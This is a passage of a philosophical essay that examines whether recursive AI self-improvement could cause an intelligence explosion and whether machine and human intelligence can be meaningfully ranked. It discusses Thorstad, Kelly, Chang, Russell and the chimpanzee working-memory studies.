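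Chalmers recognises that physics rules out the literal conclusion. Ord identifies an earlier obstacle. When improvement comes in separate generations, it can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however much each generation adds. He thinks this very unlikely. Rewriting the software tools around an existing model may take seconds, but designing a better way to train a model takes months, and a new chipmaking technology can take decades. Research could shorten each of these times, but probably not indefinitely.

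Solomonoff's argument also concerns only speed, and Hutter argues that an explosion of speed is not necessarily an explosion of intelligence. He imagines a simulated society in which the inhabitants and their surroundings all run a thousand times faster. The inhabitants would make the same decisions as before and would notice nothing, except perhaps that the world outside had slowed down. (Chalmers replies that some processes would probably not accelerate, which would give the change away.)

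If only the thinker speeds up, it has more time to reflect on each observation, so it should make better decisions, though Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. Extra speed helps when the method of thinking can use it and the decisions can still be improved. A chess program can use the extra time to look further ahead and find better moves, but a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly gains nothing.

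*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's example of a dog whose brain runs faster and faster but which still never beats a decent human at chess. The dog lacks something that more time does not supply. An explosion of speed would support amplification only if it made the first machines better at designing their successors, as extra speed makes a chess program better at chess.

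### Whether such growth could last

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the explosive growth that is supposed to follow. An explosion needs growth to stay very fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and he argues that a claim so far outside ordinary experience needs correspondingly strong evidence. Rapid growth often stops. For example, a famous 1960 model fitted to the accelerating rise in world population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100.

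Thorstad expects growth in machine intelligence to slow down too, partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put in vastly more labour and money, as the productivity of its research fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with machines would not remove it.

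That is right as far as it goes, but machines could also increase the number of researchers. Ord describes a model, adapted from the economics of growth, in which A is the efficiency of AI software. Doubling A allows the same computers to run twice as many AI researchers. With hardware fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to:

A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how well extra researchers add to each other's work, and is 1 if they never duplicate each other's efforts, while β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With invented values of 0.8 for λ and 0.5 for β, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 23%, so progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If β is 1 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%. Ord cautions that this models an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence.

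The value of λ is disputed. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the possibility of an explosion in *Rebooting the Singularity*, and in an online discussion of the paper Kirk-Giannini argued that copies of one outstanding researcher would do about as well as the same number of new recruits. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, while a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. A critic replied that a firm staffed entirely by copies of one person would have all of that person's blind spots. Both points seem fair, and the critic's matters more as the number of copies grows.

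Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a process has ten equal parts and nine of them become infinitely fast, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits and costs are also obstacles, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt unlimited acceleration, but they allow a great deal of progress first. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and it then got no faster, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

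Thorstad's last argument is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes. If intelligence had risen in step with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would accept. This is a good reason not to treat hardware as a measure of intelligence. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence, because they are measured in Elo ratings, and the same gains look exponential when expressed as odds of winning. That does not prove the proportionality thesis, since a critic can just as reasonably prefer Elo.

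On balance, Thorstad argues persuasively that nobody has shown growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, but he has not shown that it would stop soon after machines passed us. Several later writers take an intermediate position. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise treats rapid, dangerous self-improvement as credible, though it considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates from current data that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology.

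### How much AI research machines can do

To design their successors, machines must be able to do AI research, and they already do a good deal of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By then, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, although they rarely did high-level planning. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

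OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates agents' success separately from effort. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

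Many tests of how well agents do AI research give them a number to improve, and agents have beaten expert humans at some of these. Choosing a hypothesis, or recognising that an approach has failed, is harder to score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested these skills using the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was given each question, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits and full web access. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for NeurIPS.

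The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing course, and they used less than half of their model budget. A repeat on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, produced nearly all the same failures.

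Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would remove that bias, but Kirgis and colleagues consider it too unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The agents' failures suggest that judgement about what to try is currently one of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. That could change quickly, since OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Even if a machine passed every such test, that would show only that machines can take a first step in the series. It would not establish whether the proportionality thesis is true, because the thesis is about how the size of the steps changes.

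### Surpassing people without an explosion

In the series of halving gains, the proportionality thesis fails and intelligence levels off 21% above its starting point. If the first machine in that series is already more intelligent than any person, every later one is too. Machines could therefore surpass us without amplification, with human engineers making all the necessary improvements.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large collectives of AI systems, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Recursive improvement might speed up the other three, but each could make progress without it. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, is undecided about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but he expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects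 soon. A critic who disproved the proportionality thesis would give good reason to expect a slower and perhaps smaller rise in machine intelligence, but would need a separate argument to show that machines will not surpass us, or that the claim that they will has no clear meaning.

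## The claim that kinds of intelligence cannot be ranked

Kevin Kelly makes the best-known argument that the prediction has no clear meaning. In his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he answers five common assumptions about superhuman AI with five counterclaims. One is that "intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept". Another is that people do not have general-purpose minds and machines will not either. Several computer scientists and philosophers defend parts of this argument, but most stop well short of calling the comparison meaningless.

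### No ladder of intelligence

Kelly objects to picturing intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with small animals near the bottom, a genius higher up and plenty of room above for machines. He compares this to the old ladder of being, which placed fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals and humans at the top. A more accurate diagram of evolution is a disc, with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim. Cockroaches, ferns and humans all come from lineages that have reproduced without a break for three billion years, so none is more evolved than the others.

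This comparison is not enough to support his claim. A cheetah and a tortoise are equally evolved in his sense, and the cheetah is still faster. The disc is a good reason to stop thinking of evolution as a climb towards humans, but it doesn't show whether species differ in intelligence.

Kelly's argument from animal abilities is better. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has scientific evidence for any such ranking, because zoologists measure many types of cognition in different ways and have no single measure that covers them all. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond human memory, but most of its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Minds therefore differ in kind as well as in degree.

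Kelly expects engineers to invent forms of thinking that no animal has, just as they took inspiration from flapping wings but built aircraft with propellers and fixed wings, a form of flight that no animal uses. He expects these new forms of thinking to help solve problems that people could not solve alone. He thinks it is more accurate to call such machines different from us than smarter, though people will want to call them smarter. Nobody has a measure of complexity good enough to settle whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and he expects the same problem in comparing minds.

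The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a narrower objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He criticizes Bostrom's differential equations for the growth of intelligence because they treat it as one quantity with a definite value. Although Bostrom would presumably call this a simplification, Davis argues that important parts of the argument depend on it, especially the expectation that machines will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Brain size and processing speed are single quantities, but we do not know how they relate to intelligence across animals, since we have no useful measure or even definition of intelligence that applies to all of them.

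*Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), a response from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes. The objection may describe Bostrom's considered view accurately, but an equation for intelligence has to treat it as a single variable, whatever the equation's author believes.

Davis's objection is about measurement, and he still ranks clear cases. He accepts as "true and important" the point that Einstein and the village idiot are close together compared with a man and a mouse. That point places people above mice and compares the sizes of two gaps, yet on the same page he denies that anyone can measure intelligence across animals. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a reply to Davis on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that intelligence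 is not a single quantity but still maintains that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Kelly also denies that human intelligence is general. He considers it a very specific type that evolved to keep our species alive on this planet and occupies a corner of the space of possible minds. He expects machines to be specialised too, because no engineer can optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind would do many jobs tolerably but none very well.

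Two leading AI researchers argued publicly about this in December 2025. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reports that LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that our own apparent generality is "simply an illusion". As an example, he said that people play chess badly because they do not have enough memory to search through many lines of play.

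Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

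LeCun and three colleagues answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They argue that people have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. We feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good only compared with other people, since writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult.

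The disagreement is smaller than its tone suggests. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and Goldfeder and colleagues about what it can learn with the resources it has. Both sides agree that people can quickly learn a wide range of impressive things. If general intelligence is defined by the range of goals a system can achieve, people have a good deal of it, though a machine could have more.

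People can be ranked against machines even if human intelligence is not general. Anyone who says that people are bad at chess is already ranking them below machines at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new aim for the field, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks they cannot do. A comment on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as expecting machines to eventually surpass human intelligence "in all domains where humans are intelligent". If he is right that human intelligence is not general, this should if anything be easier to achieve, because machines would have fewer tasks to master.

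The argument from trade-offs is also weaker than it looks. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning algorithm works best on every problem. They conclude that a system that folds both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to fold proteins as well as a specialist. But a machine can surpass people without beating specialist machines, just as a good decathlete loses to specialists in most events but still beats an ordinary person in all ten. The theorem also covers every possible problem, including countless problems nobody will ever want to solve, so it doesn't show that getting better at some human tasks makes a machine worse at others.

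### Strange intelligence and the choice of weights

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue more carefully against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Like most writers on AI, they define intelligence in terms of achieving goals. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system may do well with some and badly with others, so intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody has a definitive list of these dimensions or a definitive way to weight them.

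Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a researcher who tries to score intelligence anyway. The researcher sorts cognitive tasks into types, weights each type, measures a system's performance and combines the results, perhaps with a penalty so that one excellent result can't offset incompetence at something important. This procedure, Model X, might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. There will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

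A small example with invented marks out of 100 shows how this can happen. The last two columns give weighted averages.

| | Recalling facts | Translating | Running a kitchen | Equal weights | Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 66 |
| Machine | 95 | 80 | 20 | 65 | 75.5 |

Two weightings, neither of them absurd, give opposite rankings. The person is ahead by five points when the weights are equal, and the machine is ahead by nine and a half when factual knowledge counts for more.

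However, the choice of weights does not leave everything open. The machine leads by 35 points on facts and 20 on translation, and trails by 70 in the kitchen. If the three weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, in the order of the table, the machine has the higher score when:

35w₁ + 20w₂ > 70w₃

The weights add up to 1. However the rest is divided, the person wins if the kitchen's weight is more than a third, and the machine wins if that weight is less than two ninths. Two evaluators who disagree on the exact weights can still agree on the winner, as long as they roughly agree on how much kitchens matter.

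Chilson and Schwitzgebel also criticise "human level" as a standard. It shifts over time. People stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. It also favours what our species happens to do well. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and their plans would fail quickly at the bottom of the sea. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, though they are bad at spelling, so one could ask why they aren't the standard.

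Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "strange intelligence" to mean much the same as what other researchers call jagged abilities. Image-recognition programs, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a human eye to detect. Some critics treat such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. They also give little weight to AI systems' high scores on IQ tests, because a machine that can solve test puzzles may lack the other abilities that go with that skill in people.

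Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. (Both authors note that many autistic people object to the savant stereotype.) In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable from those of a normal human. She doubts that anyone will build one, because a chatbot can write ten pages in seconds and its developers have no reason to make it worse to match a person. AI might therefore become superintelligent without passing through a humanlike stage, and anyone waiting for that stage as a warning could miss the change.

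Schneider objects only to treating the humanlike stage as a necessary step. She describes a superintelligence as a system that outsmarts people in every way possible, and she leaves open whether there will be one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more doubtful, and think people will probably keep outperforming machines at some things as long as our minds and theirs are designed differently. But this is a forecast about what machines will be able to do, and it makes sense only if we understand what it would mean for a machine to outperform us at virtually everything.

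### Four claims that people run together

The objection contains four claims, which need separate arguments:

1. Many dimensions: intelligence consists of many abilities, and a mind can be strong in some and weak in others.
2. No privileged weighting: no single way of combining these abilities into a score is the correct one.
3. Human-centred standard: "human level" reflects what our species does well and cares about.
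4. Strict incomparability: for some pairs of minds, neither is more intelligent than the other, and they are not equally intelligent either.

| | Many dimensions | No privileged weighting | Human-centred standard | Strict incomparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Yes | Says that we have no single measure, but might discover one | Yes | Implies it for people and machines, but not consistently |
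| Davis | Yes | Says that we have no useful measure across animals | Does not discuss it | Does not claim it, and ranks people above mice |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Come close, but do not claim it outright |
| Schneider | Yes | Does not discuss it | Yes | Does not claim it |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Yes | Leave open how to judge a task's importance | Yes | Do not claim it, and aim for AI that exceeds people |

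Nearly everyone in the debate, including many who expect machines to surpass us, accepts that intelligence has many dimensions. This does not imply that minds cannot be compared. Suppose that engineers raise the machine's mark for running a kitchen from 20 to 95. The machine is now ahead on all three abilities, so every weighting puts it ahead overall. The person and the machine are comparable even though there are still three abilities, no weighting of them is privileged, and the tasks are still ones that people happen to care about.

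To show that two minds cannot be ranked, a critic must also show that each is better than the other at something and that reasonable weightings disagree about which is ahead. The person and the original machine may well be such a pair. But the prediction would be meaningless only if no possible machine could be compared with a person, and the improved machine is a counterexample.

### Incommensurable and incomparable

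In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang calls two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and two items incomparable if no positive relation, such as better, worse or equally good, holds between them. She warns that it is easy, but mistaken, to infer from the lack of a common unit that no comparison is possible.

The Pythagoreans of ancient Greece discovered the original case of incommensurability when they found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. The diagonal is still longer than the side. Chang points out that modern mathematics measures both lengths on the scale of real numbers, so they do have a common measure after all. But even things that really lack a common unit can be ranked, like the items on a list of priorities.

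Memory and reasoning may well be incommensurable, meaning that nobody can say how many points of memory make up for a point of reasoning. If so, the weighted scores in the table are only a convenience. Even then, one mind could still be better than another at both.

Philosophers use "incommensurable" in two senses, which makes the mistake easier to make. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) call two items incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. They note that other philosophers use the word for items that we can rank but not measure. A writer who shows that kinds of intelligence are incommensurable in the second sense may therefore seem to have shown that nobody can rank them.

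Chang also argues that things can be compared only in some respect, which she calls a covering consideration. One stick can be greater than another in length and smaller in mass, but it cannot simply be greater. If the consideration does not apply to the things being compared, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than a dream, the comparison can neither succeed nor fail. This suggests that the most sympathetic reading of Kelly's word "meaningless" is that "smarter than humans" is an incomplete comparison if "intelligence" does not pick out a definite consideration. The speaker can complete it, though, by adding "at chess", "at scientific research" or "at every paid job".

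The best reason to believe in true incomparability is the small improvement argument. Andersson and Hsieh illustrate it with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

The person and the original machine in the table pass the same test. Suppose the machine's mark for running a kitchen rises from 20 to 25. Everyone should agree that the machine has improved, so if it had been level with the person before, it would now be ahead. But under equal weights it still trails the person by 66.7 to 70. If both weightings are equally reasonable, neither the person nor the improved machine is ahead, so the person and the original machine were not tied.

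Some philosophers think that one item in such cases is better but that we do not know which. Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. On their view, it may be neither true nor false that the lawyer's career is better, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Chang thinks that some such items are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

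Chang's example of parity is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. A small difference in one respect should not destroy comparability, so Mozart must also be comparable with the sculptor one step up, and so on back to Michelangelo. This reasoning is questionable because it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, yet removing enough of them does.

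Whichever description is right, some comparisons can be easy even if others are hard. Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, even if nobody can rank him against Michelangelo. Similarly, a series of machines could start with one that nobody can rank against a person and improve until one is clearly more intelligent.

### What the strict claim rules out

If a person and a machine cannot be compared in intelligence, neither is more intelligent than the other. Someone who holds the strict claim about people and machines therefore cannot say that AI is inferior to human intelligence, that it is catching up, or that it will always fall short. Saying that it will always fall short ranks every future machine below people, which requires the same kind of comparison as predicting that machines will surpass people. One can consistently reject both predictions as meaningless, but not reject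 one on that ground and assert the other.

The strict claim holds that being worse at one thing is enough to make two minds incomparable. If so, we also could not call people more intelligent than squirrels, which are better at remembering where they buried acorns, or than pocket calculators, which are better at arithmetic. Few people would accept this. But anyone who agrees that people are more intelligent than squirrels overall has to explain why a machine could not be more intelligent than people in the same way, even if people still did a few things better.

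Kelly does not keep to the strict claim. Setting aside the problem of a single dimension, he asks what evidence there is that we are not already at the maximum of intelligence, which assumes that intelligence can be ranked. He also gives some kind of AI singularity a probability above zero and calls superhuman AI a remote possibility, but a meaningless statement cannot have a probability.

His more defensible claim is that machines will exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with physical work. After two centuries of industry, machines can outrun, outlift and outcut any human, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person can do. This prediction is clear, and a machine that beat us at everything would refute it. But it would remain true even if people were better at only one minor task.

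The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar shift. He called "superintelligence" an incoherent idea and compared it to "superpower". Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and anyone would recognise it, he argued, but no real physiology provides it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that an idea is coherent if we could recognise an example of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, although physics forbids it. Pinker's objection is then that superintelligence will almost certainly never exist, and that claim requires evidence about what machines can do.

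Pinker answered that he meant the word corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world and only bundles together abilities we can imagine. Aaronson points out that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The digital computer turned out to do all of these. This shows that a list of very different abilities need not be incoherent, though not that one machine will do everything people can do.

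Even if the strict claim were true of overall intelligence, little would follow about what machines could do. Chang notes that two careers may be incomparable in well-being but comparable in financial security. Similarly, a person and a machine might be incomparable in intelligence even though the machine was plainly better at designing drugs, running a company or planning a war. Kelly himself expects AI to change everything in our lives by the end of the century.

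## Comparing without a single scale

Most of Kelly's critics accept that intelligence has many dimensions but argue that a machine could still be more intelligent than a person. The strictest require the machine to do at least as well as people at everything. Others allow it to be worse at some things, and Chalmers restates the prediction without using the word "intelligence".

### Better at every component

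In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, tell good pitches from bad ones, hit accurately and hit hard. Although these skills differ, Felten has no doubt that every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than he is, because each player is far better at every skill.

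This is dominance, and it makes the choice of weights irrelevant. In the earlier example, the person scored 60 for recalling facts, 60 for translating and 90 for running a kitchen. Suppose that a machine scores 95, 80 and 92. If the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are all positive and add up to 1, the machine leads by:

35w₁ + 20w₂ + 2w₃

Every term is positive, so the machine is ahead under every weighting. Even an evaluator who gives almost all the weight to kitchens will put it more than two points ahead.

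The units don't matter either. If we replaced every mark for translation with its logarithm, the machine's mark would still be higher than the person's. Dominance depends only on who is better at each task, so it avoids the problem with scales that affects claims about how fast intelligence grows.

A reader of Felten's post objected that we know the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them fairly objectively, but may not understand the components of intelligence as well. This objection is serious because dominance depends on the list of tasks. Suppose the score for running a kitchen is the average of the scores for ordering supplies and calming a nervous cook. The machine scores 99 for ordering and 85 for calming, and the person scores 85 and 95. The averages are still 92 and 90, but the person is better at calming the cook, so the machine no longer dominates. A more detailed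 list can end dominance in this way, and adding more tasks can't restore it.

Baseball has the same problem in principle. Felten may be better than some professional at remembering the umpire's name, but a team would still know which of them to pick because it can watch them play. It doesn't need a complete list of their skills. No single game tests a whole mind, but observers can compare results in the same way for many specific activities, such as diagnosing patients or proving theorems.

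The reader also suspected that people who call machines superior are changing the standard of comparison. If human and machine intelligence differ in nature, the word "intelligence" seems to have two meanings. Comparing results largely answers this objection, because a diagnosis is right or wrong however it was reached.

Felten expects machines to surpass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, if their intelligence remains multi-dimensional. Machines may remain better at some things and people at others for a long time, as has been the case for years. People who weight the abilities differently may disagree about when machines surpass us overall. But every weighting must put the date between when machines first overtake people at one ability and when they have overtaken people at all of them, provided they don't fall behind again. That range is wide, because calculators passed us at arithmetic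 long ago and nobody knows which ability will be last.

### Better despite some exceptions

Answering Kelly doesn't require dominance. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), calls it a "rather strong assumption" and offers an argument that doesn't depend on it.

Russell accepts much of Kelly's argument. He agrees that people can't be put in a strict order of intelligence, because one person may have more spatial intelligence than another but less social intelligence. He also calls it "quite meaningless" to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of the Google search engine. But he says chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, and short-term memory is an important dimension of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, people would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter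 than a chimpanzee" would be a meaningless phrase. Russell objects that chimpanzees nonetheless survive only because humans allow it.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), which discusses the book this passage comes from, describes Russell's method as showing that an argument proves too much. In this case, Kelly's reasoning would also rule out a comparison that everybody makes.

Kelly could accept the conclusion and say that people are different from chimpanzees and much more powerful, but not smarter overall. Russell's remark about cold comfort answers this well. Refusing to call a machine smarter would make people no safer, just as chimpanzees would be no safer if we stopped calling ourselves smarter.

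### Whether chimpanzees have better memories

The weak point in Russell's argument is the claim about memory. Its best-known source is *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), in which Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before turning into white squares, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The shortest time is too short to look around the screen.

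Inoue and Matsuzawa gave this test to two of the chimpanzees and nine university students. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% of the trials right however briefly the numerals appeared. The students' scores fell as the time got shorter, to between 20% and 40% at 210 milliseconds, according to Roberts and Quillinan in *The Chimp Challenge*. The other chimpanzee, Ayumu's mother Ai, scored below the human average, so the claim that chimpanzees do better than people on this test depends on one animal.

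Ayumu had also practised much more. Each chimpanzee completed ten sessions of 50 trials, and each student completed one. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the task, and their accuracy matched Ayumu's. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two more people, who did 200 trials a day, five days a week, for 15,000 in total. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) report in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* that people trained in this way got 90% right, significantly better than Ayumu's 80%. Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, reviewed these results and withdrew the conclusion of his earlier post, "Chimps 1, Humans 0".

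Ayumu may still have an advantage when there are more numerals to remember. Roberts and Quillinan turned the task into an online game, which about 170 people played. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, 66 of the players came within 5% of Ayumu's accuracy. But Ayumu reportedly gets about 80% right with eight numerals, while the best player with nine got 18%. Roberts and Quillinan conclude that chimpanzees are better at the task than people. Their evidence about trained people is weak because the median player completed only 24 trials. The game was also slightly easier than the original, since its numerals always ran from 1 without gaps.

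Read and colleagues doubt that the task measures working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Ayumu may be relying on something more like a photographic image. Inoue and Matsuzawa varied how long the numerals were visible, but it would have been more informative to vary how long the subject had to remember them.

Read and colleagues estimate from other evidence that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, plus or minus one, compared with seven, plus or minus two, for people. For example, about a quarter of the chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea never learn to crack nuts with a stone hammer and anvil, although they watch others do it every day. Read and colleagues suggest that these animals can't keep the anvil, the nut and the hammer in mind together. This is an inference, and part of the estimate assumes that a task requires as much working memory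 from a chimpanzee as from a person. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests that Russell was wrong to say that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. At most, one chimpanzee may be better at one unusual visual task.

Without the claim about memory, people might dominate chimpanzees, and the comparison would no longer be an example of superiority without dominance. Russell needs a different example, but his argument still works with any animal that is better than us at something mental and still less intelligent overall. He can use Kelly's own squirrel, with its memory for buried acorns.

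### How large an exception can be

Whether an exception prevents a ranking depends on its size and on how much it counts. Suppose that a machine leads a person by 30 points at nineteen abilities and trails by 70 points at a twentieth. If the twentieth ability has a weight of w and the others share the rest, the machine is ahead overall when:

30(1 − w) > 70w

This is true whenever w is less than 0.3. With equal weights, each of the twenty abilities gets 0.05, so the person comes out ahead only if one ability gets more than six times its equal share. Someone might give an ability such as moral judgement that much weight, but they would have to explain why it matters so much.

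Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also rely on the gap between people and chimpanzees. Their book's website argues that a similar gap could open up between machines and people. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the site, illustrates the gap between people and chimpanzees with the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which in thirty years has gone to 77 humans and no chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" as a label for whatever in our brains makes such feats possible. They argue that the lack of a precise definition doesn't show that there is nothing to define, since people made fire long before they understood its chemistry.

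The Nobel Prize is a poor test for comparing species, since it rewards an activity that only humans attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares's other example, that the fate of the planet depends on us rather than on chimpanzees, is better because this dependence affects chimpanzees whether or not they care about human standards. It supports the claim that the two species differ greatly in ability. It doesn't show that the difference comes from one underlying property, but their argument doesn't require that.

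People can also make up for some of their weaknesses with tools. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but people have gone faster and deeper than either in vehicles they designed. Similarly, a person with a worse unaided memory than a squirrel could keep track of several thousand acorns by writing down where they were. The squirrel can't design ways to make up for its own weaknesses. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore recommend judging how general a mind is by how much it can learn rather than how much it already knows, though they admit that there is no formal way to measure this.

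Individuals can't claim all the credit for these achievements, because nobody builds a moon rocket alone. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Chalmers, notes that we also call teams, cities and nations "intelligent" when they are highly capable across a wide range of mental tasks. In that sense, humanity has become far more intelligent. Herrmann and colleagues (2007), reviewed by Read and colleagues, compared 105 German toddlers with 106 chimpanzees, most of them adults. The toddlers did better on tests of social cognition but no better on tests of physical cognition.

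This suggests that part of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from learning from one another, though the toddlers were only about two and a half, and children's physical reasoning improves rapidly after that age. If so, many machines that shared what they learned might have a similar advantage over us.

### Doing without the word "intelligence"

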